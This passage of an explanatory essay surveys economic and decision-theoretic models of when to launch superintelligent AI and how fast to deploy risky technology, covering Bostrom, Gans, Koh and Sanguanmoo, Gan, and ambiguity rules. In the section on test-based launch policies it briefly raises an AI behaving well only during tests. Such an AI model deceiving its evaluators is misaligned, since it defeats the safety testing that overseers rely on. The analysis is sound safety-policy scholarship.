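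Discounting also lengthens the best delay, because it shrinks the value of a successful launch but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The effect is greatest when progress is slow. At an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people with a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress should wait until the risk fell to 34 percent. This is because a better life after the launch makes it more important both to live until the launch and to make sure that it succeeds.

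Discounting can even shorten the delay if quality of life improves enough, because impatient people want the better life sooner. At an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles.

Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less when they already expect many. If *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted amount of life, its utility is *x*^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is again relative risk aversion. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26, based on studies in health economics. The table shows the combined effects when safety improves by 10 percent a year:

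| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A γ of 0.26 means fairly mild risk aversion. Someone with this γ would reject a coin flip between immediate death and twice as much life, but would accept it if the prize were 2.6 times as much. With a γ of 1 or more, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so nobody would launch immediately if there were any risk of it.

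### A burst of progress once the system exists

Safety work may progress unevenly. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

In one scenario, the system already exists and its risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that and 2 percent from then on. Using the assumptions in the last row of the table above, Bostrom finds that the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when the rate drops. The first 1.3 years cut the risk roughly in half,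 so if the risk starts at 50 percent, the best time to launch is when it reaches 26 percent.

If the burst is real, it can be worth reaching it sooner. Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, and the initial risk of extinction is 50 percent. Without hurrying, people would build the system in five years, pause for 1.3 more and launch at a risk of 20 percent. By Bostrom's calculation, it would be better to build it immediately if possible, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to launch five years earlier.

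That advice depends on the assumed burst, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. The calculation includes the safety work lost by hurrying, but not any extra danger that haste might cause. It also assumes that one decision-maker can set the date, whereas rival developers may not wait. Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong. For example, it might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, or move the work to less careful developers.

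Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. If the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the first scenario, at an initial risk of 50 percent, would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent, it would be 14.9 years. A commenter discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that a breakthrough would lengthen the best delay but replied that longevity research had made slow progress so far.

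### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom's last model drops the assumption that people know the initial risk, and adds safety tests. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Safety work then lowers the true risk. Each time the work has removed another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

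In the scenario where the system already exists, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The decision-maker can then launch or continue working until the next test. Bostrom finds the best choice at each point by working backwards from a distant final date. For every date and set of beliefs, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the best choice based on the test results so far. It resembles the boundaries for sequential testing, except that the system becomes safer between tests.

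The launch date then depends on the test results. In this scenario, a system with an initial risk of 1 percent launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with an initial risk of 99 percent launches after 8.9 years. Without tests, people have to choose the same pause for every system, and the best is 3.9 years. Testing lengthens the average pause to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

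In a second scenario, where safety improves twice as fast during the five-year stage, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are still better off, because the time saved outweighs the added risk. Testing increases expected utility by 3.6 percent in the first scenario and 3 percent in the second. Across all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, the smallest gain is 0.06 percent. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and imprecise. Better tests would be worth more, and any test could show researchers what to fix.

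The model assumes that a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one, so people following this policy would launch too early if an AI behaved well only during tests.

### Future generations and the value of consumption

Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), had reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He argued that people who want the most total happiness should make development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. He held this even though each year of delay loses a vast number of good lives, since advanced technology could eventually support an enormous population across the reachable universe.

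For someone who counts future people, the main reason to hurry is the risk from other existential dangers, as in Binder's model. As a rough calculation, suppose a good future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That reduction would be worth waiting up to 10 million years for if nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. But if other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, which offsets the reduction.

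Bostrom's two papers address different questions. The 2026 paper leaves the interests of future generations to later work, so its short delays are not estimates of what would be best for humanity as a whole.

In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarizes, the economist Jones studies a related choice, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. How long the planner should run it depends strongly on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people become richer.

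Suppose that a year of life today is worth five times a person's annual consumption, and that an AI would make people richer without making them live longer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 32 percent to become ten times as rich, and up to 48 percent to become a hundred times as rich. If the value of an extra unit of consumption instead falls to a quarter each time consumption doubles, the limits are 15 and 16.5 percent, and no amount of wealth could justify a risk above 16.7 percent.

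Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. This is because each increase in consumption improves a given year of life by less, while a longer life gives people more years to enjoy. Bostrom's results rely on this kind of benefit from longer life.

### Whose interests and whose consent

The best launch date differs even among people alive today. If safety improves by 10 percent a year from an initial risk of 50 percent, the basic formula gives a best delay of about 4 months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks that life beyond about 70 adds little would favor a later launch. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that a successful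 launch might end the illness and isolation that old age now usually brings.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out much of what people want. Many care about future generations, and Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström also argues that nobody should impose such a risk on people without their informed consent, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Because requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

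Bostrom answered similar objections in the LessWrong discussion. He said that the paper examines one moral view, which he does not claim is correct but which might be part of a more plausible one. He also said that people can study how a decision would affect various interests without settling who should make it. He added that concern for others can favor launching sooner as well as waiting, since people who want their children to live long may also want their parents to survive until the launch.

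That reply addresses concern for relatives who are alive now but not concern for humanity's survival, which Bostrom said would need a separate analysis. It also doesn't answer the demand for consent, because showing that a risk would benefit people doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on them.

How much people care about humanity's survival is disputed. One commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people still lived happily until they died. Neither point shows how much extinction risk people would accept for a longer life.

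Another objection is that the models treat a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that most people would find it monstrous to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the gamble is worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants.

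Bostrom replied that the now-or-never model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. These replies weaken the comparison, but the models still give no weight to the survival of humanity beyond the people now alive.

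### Sensitivity to the assumptions

Even a small concern for future generations can push back the best launch date by years. The same commenter recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for them. With an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 percent. Every delay in Bostrom's main table grows by at least four years. The commenter also found an error in that table. For an initial risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the delay should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

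The result changes so much because expected life-years hardly vary near the best date. In this example, waiting the optimal eight months instead of launching immediately adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting five years instead of eight months would lower life expectancy by about 2 percent but cut the risk of extinction from 19 to 12 percent.

Other commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. One commenter claimed that a figure of a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. That claim is wrong, because at an initial risk of 50 percent the change shortens the best delay only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. A much smaller benefit changes the delay more. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the best delay would be 19.5 years at an initial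 risk of 50 percent and 10.8 years at 20 percent. Bostrom advises readers to look at the general patterns and not the exact numbers.

The models also include no outcome worse than death. Several commenters feared that a superintelligence, or the people controlling it, could keep large numbers of people in permanent servitude or suffering. Including such outcomes would increase the loss from a failed launch, which would favor a longer delay.

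### Endless postponement

One commenter worried that people following the model would never launch. Suppose the model gives a best delay of three years. If people repeat the calculation a year later, the population will still have an average of 40 years to live, so the best delay might still be three years, and so on forever.

This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the risk falls during the wait. At an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. After one year, the risk is 45 percent and the best remaining delay is 8.4 years, so the planned launch date stays the same.

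The version with risk aversion is more vulnerable to repeated delay. At an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of only 0.1 percent a year, Bostrom's table gives a best delay of 3.1 days. The risk hardly changes in that time, so the delay is useful only because a few more days of life make a possible death slightly less bad. People who started counting their years of life afresh after three days would therefore find that they should wait another three. They can avoid this by keeping to their original plan.

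Bostrom describes other ways a delay could become permanent. People often give far more weight to immediate harms than to distant ones, so they might sincerely plan to launch in ten years and then postpone it again when the date arrives. Even without such inconsistency, each successive group of decision-makers might be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but is more concerned about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body controls the date.

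## Launching in stages and limiting the pace

In Bostrom's models, the launch is a single event with a date, but people can often launch in stages. They can offer an AI model to a few testers first, or allow a technology in some industries before others. A small first stage may reveal a danger while most of the harm can still be avoided.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In a 1980 book, the technology researcher David Collingridge described why new technologies are hard to control. Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they know too little about its harm to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A young technology is also still changing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, its effects become evident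 only as people build it into products, deploy them widely and come to depend on them.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. When a launch cannot be undone, doing it in stages still lets people change or cancel the later stages.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, even if the technology isn't used more widely, but it delays the benefits. Learning by doing comes from using the technology or scaling it up, which may cause permanent harm. The best pace depends heavily on which kind of learning is possible.

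### Why the best pace starts slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, working paper 2023, journal article 2024) assumes that society learns about a new technology's risks by waiting. In the model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time. Some of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

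Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive. As long as nothing happens, people grow more confident, and *μ* falls by *λμ*(1 − *μ*) a year. If *η* is the chance that a sector could not switch back, it should adopt the new technology when

gain from using it now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck with it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, a disaster is 20 percent likely and would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good. The old one improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Solving the model for two growth rates of the new technology gives these dates:

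| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption speeds up because the damage a sector can acceptably risk roughly doubles each time the probability of disaster, *μ*, halves. This probability falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. At first only the safest sectors can adopt the technology, but later many can at once.

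More surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that a technology that improves faster becomes worth using sooner, but the economy should take longer to adopt it fully. One reason is that permanent damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Damage that starts at 1 unit a year has a present value of about 71 units if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and 500 units if it grows by 3.8 percent. Also, faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. The result depends on the damage being larger than what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth can favor faster adoption.

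In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which stages the launch by how dangerous each use is rather than by how many people use the technology. Sectors with little potential for harm choose freely when to adopt, and the others must wait until a set date. In the basic version of the model, such a rule can always improve on no regulation.

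The weak point is the assumption that people can learn about the risk without using the technology. In the slower-growth example, nobody uses it for 18 years, yet the estimated risk falls from 20 to 9 percent. That is plausible if researchers can discover the harms in a laboratory or foresee them by analysis, but if the harms appear only in use, people would learn nothing about them in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, but leave this to later work.

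### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about AI's harms by adopting it. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption as a share of full scale. Adoption at 30 percent of full scale gives a 30 percent chance of finding the harm, and no adoption gives no chance.

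People have a reason to adopt a technology faster if they can undo the adoption. Suppose that each period of full use gains 10 if the technology is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If people learn nothing from the first period, they should adopt the technology only if the risk is below the usual 9.1 percent. If the first period shows them whether it is safe, they should adopt it fully at any risk up to 16 percent, because they can stop after one period if it proves harmful.

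A launch that people cannot scale back is different. Let *x* be the share they launch in the first period, *β* the weight on the second period (here 0.9), and *EV* the expected value of one period of full use, 10 − 110*p*. If they launch the rest after a first period with no sign of harm, the total expected value is

(*x* + *β*) × *EV* + *β* × *p* × *L* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

The last term is the value of learning. With probability *p* the technology is harmful, with probability *x* the first stage reveals it, and people then avoid the loss on the share 1 − *x* that they have not launched. The term is zero if they launch nothing, because they learn nothing, and also zero if they launch everything, because they have no decision left to make. The best first stage is

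*x* = 1/2 + *EV* ÷ (2*βpL*)

or a full launch if this exceeds 1. At a risk of 8 percent, people should launch at 58 percent of full scale. This is worth 3.5, compared with 2.3 for launching everything at once. At a risk of 10 percent, they would abandon the launch if they could not learn, but a first stage of 44 percent makes it worth 0.9. They should launch fully at once if the risk is 5 percent or less, and abandon the launch if it is above about 10.7 percent.

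Learning through use therefore makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists bolder. Gans compares its effects with those of "lab learning", the kind that Acemoglu and Lensman assume:

| | People can undo the launch | People cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Launch more at first | Launch less if the risk is below the ordinary threshold; possibly more if it is above |
| Lab learning | No change | Launch less if the risk is below the threshold; no change if it is above |

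The practical disagreement is over whether someone who thinks the launch is too risky should wait. Waiting makes sense if laboratory tests can show whether the launch is safe. If only use can show that, waiting never helps, and the choice is between a limited launch and abandonment.

A second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), considers two competing technologies whose harms again appear only in use. It finds that making developers liable for harm after the fact often works better than restricting a technology beforehand, because liability can reflect what people have learned by then. But firms in the model can switch technologies freely between periods, so the finding is weak evidence about launches that cannot be undone. A liable company also could not compensate anyone for a harm that wiped out its customers and the courts.

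### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works well even if the regulator doesn't know how a company learns about its technology or how much of the harm the company takes into account. In their model, a company chooses a technology level in each period. The level can stand for how widely the company deploys a system or how powerful it makes the system, and it can rise or stay the same but never fall. The technology is either good or bad, and a higher level benefits society if it is good and harms society if it is bad. Both time and a higher level can reveal which it is, and the company always knows at least as much as the regulator.

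The company also gives harm too little weight relative to gain. Suppose it would receive the whole gain of 10 from a safe launch but bear only 20 of the loss of 100 from an unsafe one. Its own risk threshold is then 10/30, or 33 percent, instead of 9.1 percent. Left alone, it would launch at risks far too high for everyone else.

To set an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out the scale it would choose for each period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. That scale becomes the cap for the period. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap rises over time if the evidence is good and stops rising if it is bad. In the staged example at a risk of 8 percent, the cap would be 58 percent of full scale in the first period and, if no harm appeared, 100 percent in the second.

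Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however little weight it gives to harm. In the first half of the proof, they assume that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No tax or cap can then produce a better result than the regulator's own best path, so no rule can guarantee a better one.

The second half shows that society always does at least this well under the speed limit. A company at the cap is following the regulator's path. Because it cares less about harm than society does, it would go slower only in response to bad news or the prospect of useful news, and society gains even more from that caution than the company does. If the company in the example privately learns that the risk is 50 percent, not launching saves it an expected loss of 5 and saves society an expected loss of 45.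 Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the last period to prove that society's gain is larger in every period, including the value of keeping the level low in case worse news arrives.

A regulator might later change its mind about a rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no change to the rest of it would be never worse for society and sometimes better. According to the second theorem, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee.

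To prove this, Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that any rule with the best guarantee must impose the same caps and let the company reach them without a net penalty. Such rules can differ only in how the company's payments vary below the cap. If its expected payments fall as it approaches the cap, it has a reason to continue even after bad news. A regulator free to change the rule would later flatten those payments, because a company with bad news would then stop sooner, which is better for society. Repeating the argument backwards through time leaves only the plain cap.

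The cap that provides this guarantee can also block a good launch if the company has private evidence that the risk is 1 percent but cannot convince the regulator, which still thinks it is 20 percent. A regulator that cared about average results and had a good idea of what companies know might prefer another rule. The theorems also assume that the regulator can measure the technology level and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the limits should be or who should decide.

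Speed limits can also allow time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, provided that this change becomes no easier at higher levels. The regulator then has to know how quickly such improvements will come.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of AI safety research provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) The two promises are a risk ceiling, which caps the chance of catastrophe per month, and a development deadline, which limits how much later any stage of AI development may arrive than it would at full speed. The deadline represents pressure from a rival who would take the lead if it were missed.

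Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accumulates with every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model that nobody yet understands, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. The total hazard rate is

[state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of advance] × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

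Slowing down does not reduce risk by itself. Without useful safety research, a developer that takes twice as long to cross the same range of capabilities faces the same total step hazard and twice the state hazard. In Gan's main scenario, limiting the share of computing power spent on making models more capable would, without such research, raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring developers to do their research with models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points.

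The scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more. The ceiling is a hazard of about 0.049 a month for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months. The shortest possible time is therefore

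ln(57) ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth of *S*. That fits into the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the knowledge takes more than 30 months to produce, and no policy can keep both promises.

Gan then constructs a policy, called learn-then-replay, that can let the developer keep both promises. For the first 12 months, the developer stops advancing and puts all of its computing power into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so it can repeat the original research with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent and use the rest for safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

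If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. It loses 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months but recover most of the five-year value later. If better evidence about safety research let a regulator rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the regulator could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and more computing power for customers. That version would also leave an 8 percent risk but would lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

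These figures rest on judgment, not measurement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the 75 percent figure in a worked example, where it also estimates that having outside assessors cap each company's risk would lower the figure to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause and works backwards to the required productivity of safety research, which is removing 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. Gan also cites much lower forecasts of catastrophe, with 25 percent from one forecasting group and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers, though these cover different periods and outcomes. If Gan lowers the full-speed risk and the ceiling in proportion, the required productivities stay the same, but there is less risk to remove in exchange for the lost services.

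The policy also depends on what researchers learn from today's models protecting much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless over the 18 months of development, learn-then-replay needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once an advanced system exists, which would favor a later pause. But in Gan's calculations, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2 only if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way and half of the early knowledge is lost. Even then, the later pause lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45. A late pause also does nothing about hazards above the ceiling that have already occurred.

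### Where staging fails

Staging limits the harm only if a small launch does less damage than a large one. In the examples from Gans, launching at a tenth of full scale risks a tenth of the loss. If any launch could instead cause the whole loss of 100, a first stage at that scale would take all of the risk for a tenth of the gain. At a risk of 5 percent, its immediate expected value would be 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, compared with 4.5 for a full launch. A gene drive that can spread from a small release has this problem, and so does a dangerous model once a few people have downloaded its weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can stage access to the model.

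A small stage can also be harmless and uninformative. If the harm begins only when more than half of the population uses a technology, a first stage at 44 percent will look the same whether or not the technology is dangerous. People who take the lack of harm as evidence of safety would then expand the technology's use with the risk unchanged. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm whose short-term effects are harmless but which changes people's behavior more broadly once a platform deploys it. A small trial is also unlikely to reveal failures that happen rarely.

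Launching in stages gives less protection when harm is delayed, because the first stage may have done the damage before anyone can see it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the first stage has set off a disaster, which would appear at a constant hazard rate. If the disaster would take three months on average to appear, a year without one lowers that chance to about 0.5 percent. If it would take ten years on average, the chance is still 18 percent after a year. Stages that are short compared with the delay therefore provide very little evidence, however many there are.

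*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies this problem for climate change and pandemics. A planner controls a quantity, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, that triggers a catastrophe if it passes an unknown level. The catastrophe occurs after a random delay, and the planner cannot observe when it is triggered. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy". The legacy falls as long as the planner does not raise the quantity to new levels and no catastrophe occurs. It is higher if the quantity rose to its present level quickly and recently than if it rose long ago.

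When the legacy is high, the best course depends on how much holding back would reduce the damage from a catastrophe that is already on its way. If it would help little, the planner should go further and enjoy the benefits while they last. If it would help a lot, the planner should cut the quantity sharply, wait for the legacy to fall, and then let the quantity rise again, perhaps above its earlier level. Cutting back is possible only when people can reduce the activity, as with emissions or social contact during a pandemic, so it is not an option after the release of a gene drive or a model's weights.

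## Deciding without reliable probabilities

The calculations so far all used a single probability that the launch is unsafe. Suppose instead that experts can agree only that this risk is between 1 and 20 percent. The expected value of launching in the standard example then ranges from 8.9 to −12, so expected value alone can't determine whether to launch. Decision theorists disagree about whether people in this position should choose one probability anyway or use a rule that doesn't need one.

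### Ambiguity

Ambiguity means that the evidence does not fix a single probability, which can happen when scientists have rival theories. *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (Henry and Henry, 2002) gives an example in which two theories both imply a 50 percent chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome, but one implies a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and the other 5 percent. A decision that depends only on the combined 50 percent chance involves ordinary risk, but one that depends on the chance of catastrophe involves ambiguity.

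The main argument against using a single probability is that it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. Someone restricted to single probabilities would probably give both a 50 percent chance of heads. Someone who can use a set of probabilities might give the first coin 50 percent and the second anything from 0 to 100 percent. Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection can't make up for missing information, so thinking harder will not narrow the second range.

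Sometimes no particular probability seems natural. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

Choosing a neutral number within a range is also hard, because two methods can both look impartial and lead to opposite decisions. If people treat every percentage point between 1 and 20 as equally likely, the average risk is 10.5 percent, launching is worth −1.6, and they should abandon it. If they treat every doubling of the risk as equally likely, the average is 6.3 percent, launching is worth 3.0, and they should go ahead. The evidence doesn't support one method over the other.

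In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described how ambiguity affects choices. In his example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. In each case, people prefer the bet with known odds. The pattern is common in experiments, though some studies have found it to be rarer than researchers usually assume.

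### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that people still have to choose, and that their choices imply a probability even if they had none in mind. Anyone who launches in the standard example acts as if the risk were below 9.1 percent. Varying the gain narrows the range. Someone who would launch for a gain of 12 but not for a gain of 10 acts as if the risk were between 9.1 and 10.7 percent.

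The philosopher James Joyce objects that a choice shows what a person wants only when considered together with other facts about their state of mind. Someone may pick one of two options despite being unable to compare them. A small improvement to one option can distinguish this from indifference. Someone who was exactly indifferent between launching and abandoning would launch if the gain from launching rose from 10 to 10.1, but someone who could not compare them might still be undecided.

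Bayesians can also reject Ellsberg's choices as mistakes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people are misapplying a sensible habit. In ordinary life, it is wise to refuse a bet on unknown odds because the person offering it may have rigged them. People are still wary in an experiment, where nobody can rig the urn.

Bayesians are right that nobody can avoid choosing whether to launch. But a single choice reveals only a bound on the probability the person assigns to disaster, and several choices reveal a consistent probability only if the person already chooses as a Bayesian would. Even then, that probability describes the person's behavior and may have little evidence behind it.

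### Four rules

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of launching is −100 and the worst outcome of abandoning is 0, so maximin favors abandoning. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection, that maximin depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. How likely that state is also makes no difference. Maximin would rule out the launch even if the risk were one in a billion, or if the possible loss were 1 unit instead of 100. Some of its defenders, such as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, therefore restrict it to special conditions.

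Minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields than the best option in that state. Launching has a regret of 100 if the system is unsafe, and abandoning the launch has a regret of 10 if the system is safe, so people following the rule should abandon the launch. Unlike maximin, this rule takes account of the size of the gain from a safe launch. If that gain were 150, the regret of abandoning the launch would exceed 100, and people following the rule should launch.

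Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in notes he wrote in 1951, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses. People give a weight *α* to the best case and 1 − *α* to the worst. With expected values of 8.9 and −12 as the two cases, they should launch if

*α* × 8.9 − (1 − *α*) × 12 > 0

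which requires *α* to be above about 57 percent. If they use the outcomes 10 and −100 instead, *α* must be above 91 percent.

The difficulty is choosing *α*. In a choice between launching and abandoning, weighting the two ends of the range has the same effect as choosing a probability between them. An *α* of 57 percent corresponds to a risk of 9.1 percent, the ordinary threshold. People who thought they had too little evidence to choose a probability must therefore choose a weight with no evidence at all. The rule also ignores everything between the two extremes. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and gives each position its own weight, but this requires choosing even more weights.

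The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), work with a set *C* of probabilities instead. The value of an option *f* is its lowest expected utility over the set:

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)]

People then choose the option with the highest value. Launching has a value of −12, its expected value at a 20 percent risk, and abandoning has a value of 0, so they should abandon. The rule is ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one probability, and it gives the same answers as maximin if the set contains every possible probability.

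### Adding the option to wait

Now suppose that people can also wait until they learn the truth, again losing a tenth of the gain. Waiting yields 9 if the system is safe and 0 if it is not, so its expected value is 8.91 at a risk of 1 percent and 7.2 at 20 percent. The rules then give these results:

| Measure | Launch | Abandon | Wait | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome (maximin) | −100 | 0 | 0 | Abandon or wait |
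| Largest regret | 100 | 10 | 1 | Wait |
| Lowest expected value (Gilboa-Schmeidler) | −12 | 0 | 7.2 | Wait |

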